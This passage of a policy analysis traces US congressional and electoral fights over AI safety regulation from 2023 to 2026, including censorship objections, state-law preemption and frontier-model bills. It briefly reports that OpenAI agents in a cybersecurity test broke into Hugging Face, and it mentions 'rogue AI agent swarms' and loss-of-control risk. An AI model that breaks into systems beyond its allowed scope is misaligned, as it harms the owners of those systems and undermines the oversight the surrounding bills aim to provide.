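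The largest contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Bores had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The result is therefore weak evidence about whether Democrats there wanted regulation.

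Both networks then became more cautious. A few days before the November election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

### The November 2026 results

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle. The table combines figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

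| Candidate | Main AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (Democrat), House primary, New York | Leading the Future, $8.1 million against; Public First, about $15 million for | Lost |
| Darline Graham (Republican), Senate, South Carolina | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group, $4.8 million for | Lost |
| Aaron Flint (Republican), House, Montana | Leading the Future, $590,000 for | Lost |
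| Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), House, Florida | Leading the Future, $260,000 for; Public First, $857,000 for his opponent | Won |
| Rhett Marques (Republican), House, Alabama | Public First, $960,000 for | Lost |
| Gabe Evans (Republican), House, Colorado | Public First, $600,000 against | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts (Republican), Senate, Nebraska | Public First, $274,000 for | Won |
| Mike Rogers (Republican), Senate, Michigan | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for | Lost |
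| Susan Collins (Republican), Senate, Maine | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for | Lost |

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", which is only partly fair because most of the Republicans it backed in close races lost too. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, and in a year like that a Republican could lose with any position on AI. Graham, who had said that the country needed to build data centres, lost, and so did Rogers, a Trump ally who had said in September that "we must slow down development".

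Voters' anger about AI was often about data centres. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. Opposing a data centre because it might raise electricity bills is different from wanting the government to test models for dangerous abilities, so Andrews's victory is weak evidence of support for AI safety in either sense. A June race in Utah was a better test of whether a Republican can defy the White House on safety, though it was only one local contest. Doug Fiefia, a state legislator, had refused to drop an AI transparency bill under pressure from the administration and still won his race for the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

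None of the advertisements these outlets describe presented AI safety as censorship. The closest was an Alliance for a Better Future advertisement for Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, which promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". Social conservatives had formed the group to demand tougher rules, but in Marshall's close Senate race, which he lost, it campaigned against Democrats who might write them.

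## AI safety bills in Congress from 2023 to 2025

Candidates hardly mentioned censorship in their AI ads in 2026, but Cruz had used it as an argument against AI bills in the Senate in 2024. Between 2023 and 2025, Congress passed none of the main bills to test powerful models or make companies report on their risks. It also refused to stop states from regulating AI. The one prominent AI bill that became law, the Take It Down Act, requires platforms to delete certain images. Cruz wrote it with a Democrat.

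### The Hawley and Blumenthal framework

In September 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal published a one-page framework for a federal AI law. It would have required companies to get a licence from a new oversight body to develop the most advanced general-purpose models, or to use AI for risky purposes such as facial recognition. It would also have let people sue companies over harm from AI, with no Section 230 protection for the companies. The framework went much further than Biden's order, which required only reports. A licensing body is the kind of gatekeeper that Lukianoff warned about.

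The two senators never turned the whole framework into a bill. Only the part on Section 230 reached the Senate floor. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Cruz blocked it, arguing that it could hold back American AI development. The Senate never voted on licensing, so nobody knows how many Republicans would have rejected it as censorship.

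### Two bills before the Commerce Committee

The Senate Commerce Committee took up eight AI bills on July 31, 2024, about two weeks after the Republican convention approved its platform. Democrats controlled the committee under Maria Cantwell of Washington, and Cruz was its senior Republican.

The Future of AI Innovation Act would have established AISI in law, so that a president could not close it just by revoking an order. The institute would have written voluntary standards and tests, and Cantwell told the committee that the bill placed no new requirements on companies. The official record, U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), lists four Republican cosponsors, including Blackburn and Todd Young of Indiana. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill that week, according to Transformer.

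Thune and Klobuchar's accountability bill, introduced in November 2023, was stricter. Companies using "high-impact" AI systems to make decisions about matters such as credit, jobs or health care would have had to report to the Commerce Department on how they managed the risks. Companies using "critical-impact" systems, such as those tied to infrastructure, would have had to carry out detailed risk assessments. The *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) lists four sponsors from each party.

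The committee had already pulled the AISI bill from a planned markup in May, according to DLA Piper. Axios (2024) reported that by the day before the July session, Cruz had filed dozens of amendments, including one that would have replaced the AISI bill entirely. The table shows what happened to the main amendments, based on the recording Forbes posted.

| Amendment | Bill | Result (votes for and against) |
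|---|---|---|
| Bar environmental assessments of AI (Cruz) | AISI | Failed, 12–14 |
| Rescind Biden's AI order (Cruz) | AISI | Failed, 12–14 |
| Make Congress approve international agreements on AI regulation (Cruz) | AISI | Failed, 11–15 |
| Ban agency policies that promote listed ideas about race, sex and bias (Cruz) | AISI | Accepted without a separate vote |
| Audit agencies' use of outside fellows and consultants (Cruz) | AISI | Accepted without a separate vote |
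| Limit enforcement to critical infrastructure (Cruz) | Thune–Klobuchar | Failed by voice vote |
| Stop the Federal Communications Commission from regulating AI in political advertisements (Schmitt) | Thune–Klobuchar | Failed, 12–14 |

Cruz said the AISI bill would set up a "radical" institute "run by White House political officials and members of big tech", according to MeriTalk. He read out risks from NIST's new guide to generative AI, including misinformation, environmental impacts and "systemic biases", and claimed that the bill would make the guide the standard for regulating AI. He also feared that officials would bring in European rules through agreements with foreign governments. The bill made the institute's standards voluntary, so his claim about regulation was a prediction. It had some basis, since other agencies can write voluntary standards into their own rules.

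Young was the only Republican to vote with the Democrats on foreign agreements, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024). Cruz described his amendment as a way for Congress to know what officials were doing, but it would have stopped any such agreement from taking effect until both chambers approved it. Cantwell objected that even a non-binding memorandum with Japan on testing materials might then need a vote.

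### The "no woke AI" amendment

The committee approved Cantwell and Young's bill with an amendment from Cruz that banned much of what Republicans had called censorship. Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) called it the "no woke AI" amendment. The amendment directed the president to bar federal agencies from requiring, recommending or encouraging any of 13 ideas. The first nine are general claims about race and sex, such as that the United States is fundamentally racist, and closely follow Trump's 2020 order on diversity training.

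The last four concern AI. In the version that the U.S. Congress (2024) printed that December, agencies could not recommend that developers:

- design AI systems "in an equitable way" to prevent disparate impacts
- modify input data for the same purpose
- assess a system's effects on equity before using it

The bill would also have barred federal agencies from having a policy of reviewing a developer's input data to make sure that the technology "meets the view of that Federal agency of what constitutes bias or misinformation". This came close to directly answering the charge that officials would control what models say, although it covered input data and not a model's answers. The ban would have applied to Republican officials too.

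The other three items had less to do with speech. An agency that enforces fair lending law could not have advised banks to check their software for disparate impact. Civil rights advocates therefore had grounds to oppose the amended bill. Yet Klobuchar included the amendment in her motion to approve the bill, and no Democrat spoke against it. They may have expected to remove it later or thought that a permanent institute justified accepting it.

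### Thune's reply and the vote on political advertisements

Cruz spoke longest about cost when he attacked the Thune–Klobuchar bill. He said that banks, hospitals and colleges already answered to other regulators, and that another layer of rules would raise prices. He also said the bill could help the Biden administration pursue policies that "the radical left wishes to use to censor speech", but he did not explain how reports on systems such as a bank's lending software would do that.

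Thune answered that the bill was "not at all" based on Biden's order, which he also thought was the wrong approach. He called his bill a risk-based alternative that would give companies more certainty, because executive orders "come and go with every administration". He pointed out that it exempted companies already subject to similar rules and didn't make them hand over data. The censorship objection had evidently not persuaded him or the other Republican sponsors, Wicker, Capito and Lummis.

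The committee's clearest dispute over speech concerned rules that the Federal Communications Commission was considering for AI in broadcast political advertisements. Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri said the commission had no legal authority to "censor political speech" shortly before an election. Klobuchar replied that fakes had hurt both parties. Her examples included a fake image of Trump hugging Anthony Fauci and a robocall that imitated Biden's voice. Schmitt's amendment failed by the same 12–14 vote as the attempt to rescind Biden's order.

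The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) recorded that both main bills then passed by voice vote, which does not show how many members objected. Members asked for a recorded vote on a separate bill to give researchers access to computing power, and it passed 19–7, with Cruz and six other Republicans against. Opposition to AI bills was therefore common among the committee's Republicans, but about half of them were willing to support one.

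### Why nothing passed in 2024

Supporters hoped to attach the AISI bill to the annual defence bill. In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte of California had sponsored a similar measure, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which the Science Committee approved in September 2024. He proposed a centre with a matching name, leaving out the word "safety" nine months before Lutnick did. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) compares the two bills. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* found that Republicans were the most hopeful about passing a version before the session ended.

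Cruz and a few other Republican senators kept the AI bills out of the defence bill. Cruz told Axios (2024) that he saw the AI bills as an extension of Biden's regulatory approach, even though the AISI bill now contained his own amendment banning "woke" policies, which addressed his most specific complaint about speech. He may have doubted that officials would obey the ban, but he objected more broadly to the government developing AI standards at all.

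The election gave Republicans another reason to refuse. Axios (2024) reported in November that they could expect better terms once they took control, and that Democrats wanted to spend Congress's 24 remaining working days confirming judges. House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, discussed a package of AI measures, but Axios (2024) reported that they reached no deal. Cantwell formally reported both the AISI and Thune–Klobuchar bills to the Senate only on December 18. That day, Congress gave final approval to a defence bill whose AI provisions, according to Mintz (2024), mostly set up military pilot programmes.

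Even a bill without serious opposition could fail in those weeks. The Senate passed the Take It Down Act by unanimous consent in early December, and congressional leaders added it to a government funding bill. That package collapsed after Trump and Musk attacked it for reasons unrelated to the act. The AISI bill might therefore have failed even without Cruz, though he and his allies made sure that it missed its best chance.

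Both bills expired with that Congress. Thune became majority leader in January 2025, which gave him control of the Senate's schedule, but no version of his bill reached the floor that year. Cantwell and Young reintroduced theirs in February 2026, with CAISI in place of AISI, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026).

### The House task force

House Republicans gave two very different accounts of AI policy in December 2024. The Judiciary Committee's staff warned of censorship, while a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats published 85 recommendations, many of which assumed the government should help manage AI's risks. Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, chose the task force's members, and Obernolte led it with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat.

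*Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) reports that the task force's members agreed that biased data could harm civil rights. They wanted people to stay involved in important decisions, agencies to understand how AI can discriminate, and developers to have standards for reducing bias. These positions were close to the part of Biden's executive order that Republicans disliked most. The members also supported federal work on evaluating AI systems.

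The task force asked Congress to weigh the risks of fraud and political interference from synthetic content against the First Amendment, and to focus on demonstrable harms. It did not yet see a sufficient case for restricting models whose weights anyone can download. It described several options for preempting state laws, including a temporary ban, but recommended only a study.

The task force shows that House Republicans could accept work on bias when Democrats presented it as discrimination in decisions. But the task force could not write law, and it is easier to agree that a problem exists than to agree on a duty or a penalty. Kudrin and colleagues thought it unclear whether the report would influence Congress, because the incoming administration insisted on light regulation.

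### The attempt to bar state AI laws

Five months later, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill in May 2025 by one vote.

Because Republicans were using reconciliation, the ban needed a budgetary purpose, so Cruz rewrote it as a condition on federal money. States that regulated AI would lose access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to The Texas Tribune. Cantwell argued that the wording also endangered the about $42 billion that Congress had already set aside for broadband. Democrats reasoned that the Commerce Department might be able to take back existing grants from states that kept their AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise*.

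Supporters mostly argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China. The Club for Growth, a conservative campaign group, said that "states like California & Colorado shouldn't regulate AI to death" in the Senate Commerce Committee's collection of endorsements, *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Supporters relied much more on cost and competition than on the censorship argument, even though Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination would have been an obvious target for it.

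The opposition included Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. If all 47 Democrats voted to remove the provision, these four could give them a majority. John Cornyn was also uneasy because Texas, his state, had just passed its own AI law. GovTech's *Ted Cruz's Campaign to Keep Government Out of AI* reported that the Heritage Foundation called the proposal a "federal AI power grab". Republican governors had also objected.

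Cruz tried to win back Blackburn, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. At the end of June they agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws, including those on child safety and people's likenesses. But an exempted law still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and opponents said companies would use this phrase to challenge almost any rule. Woolf reports that Bannon and others protested to Blackburn's office. She withdrew from the deal within about a day and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision.

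The Senate approved their amendment to remove the ban by 99 votes to 1 early on July 1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the ban, and Cruz voted to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because the ban had "lost virtually all support before a vote", as StateScoop reported, and its supporters had no reason to defend it once it was sure to fail. Still, Republican leaders had failed to hold 50 votes for a ban that many technology companies wanted.

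They tried again in December with the annual defence bill. Trump supported the idea, but the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit", according to Quartz. MeriTalk confirmed that the final text left it out. Trump signed his order against state AI laws a few days later.

### Hawley and Blumenthal's risk evaluation bill

Hawley and Blumenthal followed in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which dropped licensing but kept compulsory oversight. Developers would have to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A company that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

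The programme would look for dangers such as loss of human control, use by hostile states and attacks on critical infrastructure. The bill has no provisions on hateful content or misinformation, and it lists the erosion of civil liberties among the harms to prevent. Conservatives who objected only to bias rules would have little reason to oppose it, but people worried about prior restraint would have more, because a company could not lawfully release a model until it had cooperated with the government.

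The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chaired, and received no markup or vote in 2025. Three months is a short time, so the delay proves little by itself. But Cruz's own SANDBOX Act, introduced in the same month as the bill, took the opposite approach. It would let AI companies ask regulators to waive or modify existing rules, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*.

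Cruz had also given a reason unrelated to speech, which removing a bill's provisions on bias and misinformation would not address. After Musk told him that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of machines taking over, Cruz said on his podcast that he would rather have American "killer robots" than Chinese ones.

### The Take It Down Act

Cruz and Klobuchar's Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, or to threaten to do so. It covers real photographs and realistic fakes made with AI. It requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to look for copies. The FTC can penalise platforms that do not comply.

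The Senate passed the Take It Down Act again by unanimous consent in February 2025, and the House approved it in April by 409 votes to 2. Both opponents were Republicans. One of them, Thomas Massie of Kentucky, called the bill "ripe for abuse". Trump signed it on May 19, and Cruz later described it as "the only law in modern times regulating AI".

The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other free speech groups warned that 48 hours is often too little time to check a complaint, so platforms would delete lawful images to be safe. The act protects platforms that remove a lawful image in good faith, but sets no specific penalty for people who file false requests. In March 2025, Trump told Congress that he planned to use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online. His remark does not change what the law covers, but a platform might find it hard to refuse a powerful person's complaint.

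The Take It Down Act restricts speech more than the AISI bill would have, because it requires private companies to delete posts under threat of federal penalties, whereas AISI would have published voluntary standards and tested models. Yet Cruz wrote Take It Down and opposed the AISI bill when the committee considered both on the same morning. He called Take It Down "a tailored solution to a real problem", in contrast to most of the other AI bills.

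There is a principled case for treating the forbidden images differently from misinformation. The law defines them by what they show and whether the person consented, so no official has to decide whether a political claim is true. Misinformation is harder to define so clearly. Courts in several states, including Illinois and Vermont, had already upheld similar laws. The law also relies on the person pictured to request removal, while CISA had forwarded posts on the government's behalf.

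The vote on political advertisements supports this explanation. That proposal also concerned deepfakes, and the commission was considering disclosure, a milder remedy than deletion. Republicans still voted together against letting the proposal proceed. They apparently cared more about whether a rule affected political argument than about how severely it restricted speech.

Distrust of Democratic officials is a weaker explanation than it appears. Cruz introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, when Biden's appointees ran the FTC, so he was willing to let them enforce it. The bill also benefited politically from Melania Trump's campaigning, the support of large platforms, and teenage victims' evidence of an undisputed harm. Sponsors of bills on catastrophic risk, by contrast, have to ask for rules before the worst harm occurs.

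Republicans would have had even less reason to fear censorship if they had judged AISI only by its tests of hacking and biology. Cruz objected to the agency's guidance on misinformation and bias, its ties to Biden's order, and the idea of federal AI standards. A bill can limit that guidance, as the committee's did in 2024, but such limits don't address his objections to the order or to federal standards.

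## The 2026 negotiations over federal AI safety law

In September 2026 Cruz was helping to write a bill that would let the government block the release of dangerous AI models. Two years earlier he had attacked a bill that would have written AISI into law and let it publish voluntary standards. By early December Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models, but its members had mostly stopped describing such bills as censorship. They argued instead about state laws, competition with China and who should test the models.

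Two security incidents in 2026 explain part of the change. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in Washington after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. The model's hacking abilities worried Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. Both cases were about computer security rather than opinions, which made it harder to treat AI safety as another name for content moderation.

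### What the bills would require

Some AI measures still had support from both parties in 2026, and the House Science Committee approved AI bills in June by 29 votes to 0. The parties found it harder to agree on duties for the developers of the most capable models.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first large attempt on June 4 with the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 (GAAIA), which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes as a 269-page discussion draft. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, issue a safety report before releasing a new frontier model, and report accidents to CAISI. Private auditors licensed by CAISI would check the developers'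 work. The draft would also write CAISI into law, using text that DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces to Cantwell and Young's bill.

In return, states would lose the power to regulate AI development for three years, which drew most of the opposition. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". Bullock thought GAAIA was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but that its preemption would make it do more harm than good. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced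 AI.

Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 operations, but counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Its duties depend on the developer's size:

- Any developer above the threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
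- A developer that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and earned more than $50 million, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an independent auditor every year.
- A developer that has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion must also let a licensed private verifier judge, at least every six months, whether its safeguards are good enough.

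The verifier assesses whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This relies heavily on judgement, since nobody has a reliable way to estimate either the benefits or the risk.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". After being served a provisional order, the developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the department would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would expire after at most 45 days. To keep the model offline longer, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. That order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings. The developer could ask a court to review the evidence only after a final order, so the model could be offline for about six weeks before then.

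The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower than GAAIA's but has no end date. It would stop states from imposing their own rules on developers about disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks, such as those involving weapons and loss of control. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the targets as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill. States could still enforce civil rights and child protection laws against organisations that use AI. Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination would therefore probably survive, although Trump had singled it out in Order 14365, saying it forced models to give false answers.

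In the Senate, Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar negotiated over a bill but never published its text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises what aides and a lobbyist told Reuters about it. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a "duty of care", which would require them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block some unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the Secretary of Commerce might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions.

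Hawley and Blumenthal kept pressing for their 2025 bill, which would have the Energy Department test the largest models and bar companies from releasing them without taking part in the testing. Hawley argued in September that the bill would formalise what the administration was already doing. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes him as wanting "to put a little more process around it".

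Two shorter bills dealt with "kill switches", which shut down a model in an emergency. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed requiring one that companies would control. A bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Moran was willing to give the department this power even though it housed CISA and had drawn most of the Republican anger over social media.

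| Proposal | Tests or audits | Power to stop a model | State law | Protection of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAAIA draft | Audits by private verifiers licensed by CAISI | Verifiers refer imminent dangers to the Attorney General | Bars state rules on AI development for three years | A study of official pressure on AI companies |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Yearly audits, and assessments every six months for the largest developers | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model | Bars state rules for developers on catastrophic risk, with no end date | No separate clause, but excludes publicly available information |
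| Cruz–Thune–Klobuchar draft | Undecided | The government can block a release, subject to a court challenge | Overrides state AI laws | No published text |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Compulsory tests at the Energy Department | No release without taking part | None reported | Lists the erosion of civil liberties as a harm to prevent |
| Kennedy bill | None reported | Companies control a kill switch | None reported | None reported |
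| Lieu–Moran bill | None reported | A kill switch, and shutdown orders from Homeland Security | None reported | None reported |

### The dispute of September 2026

The Senate negotiators seemed close to agreement in early September. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that they were divided over how far the bill should go.

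During the same days, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared their companies' products could threaten human existence. Amodei published an essay arguing that developers should "pace the frontier", and leaders at OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceX also called for restraint. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) found that the warnings revived several bills. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger, and asked for a vote.

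Trump replied on September 14. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", comparing it to the investigations into his links with Russia, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also argued that regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it, that China would do nothing to slow its own AI, and that data centres would bring enormous economic growth. He did not repeat the charge that AI safety was a way to censor conservatives, on which he had based his campaign against Biden's order.

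Speaker Johnson was less dismissive but reached much the same conclusion. He told NBC that he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", and two days later said that companies "can self-police". He argued that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. The House then left for a recess that lasted until after the election. Among Senate Republicans, John Barrasso, the majority whip, saw no solution ready for a vote. Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write the first rules, some of which Congress could later put into law.

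Democrats helped delay a bill too. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, told the Senate that any federal law needed independent testing and strong standards, and she opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal one. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. According to Stan, the main dispute was over who would run the tests. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before August, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that by the end of September he and Klobuchar agreed the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said he was "frustrated" and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

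Cruz described his aim as preventing biological and nuclear catastrophes. He also accepted, at least for negotiation, a power to block models, which Biden's order had never contained. Reluctance to let the government run the tests could still come from the old fear of a speech regulator, but the reporting does not include that explanation.

Individual senators tried to get around the deadlock by asking for unanimous consent. Kennedy planned to do so on September 16 because, he told Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, a fuller AI bill "would be impossible" before the election. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. One senator can block a unanimous consent request, so the objection is weak evidence of how many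 Republicans were opposed.

### The White House accord

On September 29, the day the standstill in the Senate became public, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. "Super Intelligence" was the administration's new name for AI in general. Trump had called the danger a hoax two weeks earlier, and the accord gave companies a way to promise restraint without a law. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) gives the deadline for hiring the auditors as December 31.

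The accord resembles the promises that Biden obtained in July 2023, and Republicans had argued that such promises are not really voluntary when the government can punish a company that refuses. Trump made that threat easier to see than Biden had. On the day he called AI risk a hoax, he wrote, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" Under the test in *NRA v. Vullo*, a reference to prosecution is stronger evidence of coercion than anything in NIST's guide to generative AI. But *Vullo* concerns threats meant to suppress speech, and the published commitments cover auditors and safety teams, not what models tell their users.

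The administration also seems to have gone further in private. Hashim and colleagues describe a proposal to license frontier models as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach", which suggests that officials already approve releases informally. If so, a developer has no published standard to meet and no clear decision to challenge in court, so people worried about censorship have some reason to prefer a narrow statute to the current arrangement.

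### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates complained that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Next Web, and Anthropic promised to revise the wording on state laws because it was "not precise enough".

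The advocates were right that requiring the government to go to court first would make it harder for officials to stop a dangerous model. If a model were already helping attackers break into hospitals, a delay of a few days could cause serious harm. But the requirement is also the strongest protection for speech in any of the year's proposals. Anthropic had both a principled and a commercial reason to want it, because in June an order with almost no explanation had cut the company off from its own customers.

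### After the November elections

Democrats' victories in November changed who would write the next bills, and the drafts they published within a month no longer included preemption of state laws. On December 4, Hashim and two colleagues compared three of the drafts. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what’s politically acceptable".

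Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act requires the least because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte had not signed on to it, although Trahan said they were still talking. Without the promise of a single national rule, he and other Republicans have less reason to accept new duties for developers.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on private verifiers.

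The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy, whom the Public First network had supported in her primary. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable if their models harmed outsiders by acting in ways the developers had not intended. CAISI could limit how fast a developer increases its models' abilities, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Secretary of Commerce's power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately, but most of the other rules would take effect after 18 months.

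These bills would give officials more power over models than Biden's order did, and a Democratic Congress would write them. Republicans could easily revive the censorship charge, especially against the MONITOR Act, because a licence is the clearest form of advance approval. The charge would be weak as long as the standards covered only weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but much stronger if a later amendment added misinformation or bias.

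Sponsors will have to reintroduce all the 2026 bills when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Lieu had privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats won the House, and Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wanted one in the Senate with subpoena power. Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, reports that Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked candidates for majority leader to put AI safety on their first-day agenda. Citing The New York Times, Faisal also blames part of the delay on committees competing to control AI policy, a competition that a select committee might settle or join.

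Even with control of both chambers, Democrats will need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate or to override a veto from Trump. Basu predicted before the election that agreement on AI regulation was unlikely until early 2029 whichever party won Congress, though lobbying and public pressure might lead to narrower measures. The September standstill fits that prediction. Trump's willingness to sign the accord is a small reason to doubt it, because he has already asked companies to hire auditors and might accept a law that requires them to.

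### How often censorship was the deciding objection

The table lists opponents' objections to each proposal except the December bills, which opponents had hardly had time to respond to. A dash means that nobody seems to have recorded that objection. The first row covers arguments against federal restrictions in general, which Trump and Johnson mostly made without naming a bill.

| Proposal | Speech | Preemption | Cost or competition with China | Favour to large firms | Opposition from Trump |
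|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new federal restriction | – | – | Johnson, Trump | Trump's allies in venture capital | Called the danger a "hoax" |
| GAAIA draft | Cato Institute, in part | Roy, House Democrats, Bullock | Cato Institute, on compliance costs | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | – | Some Democrats and safety advocates | – | – | – |
| Cruz–Thune–Klobuchar draft | – | Cantwell, if federal standards are weak | – | – | – |
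| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | – | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic's draft | – | Critics of its wording on state laws | – | – | – |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Cato Institute | – | Cato Institute | – | – |
| GUARD Act | The Blaze | – | – | – | – |

The last two proposals mainly address issues other than catastrophic risk. Blackburn's 291-page draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, combines provisions on AI with rules on children's online safety and digital imitations of people. The Cato Institute thought it was a poor way to keep the United States in the lead, and AlterNet's *'Make users numb'* reports that Cato also objected on free speech grounds. The GUARD Act concerns children's use of chatbots. The Blaze's opinion article *Overzealous AI regulation is a danger to free speech* (2026) attacked the bill on free speech grounds after the Senate Judiciary Committee had approved it.

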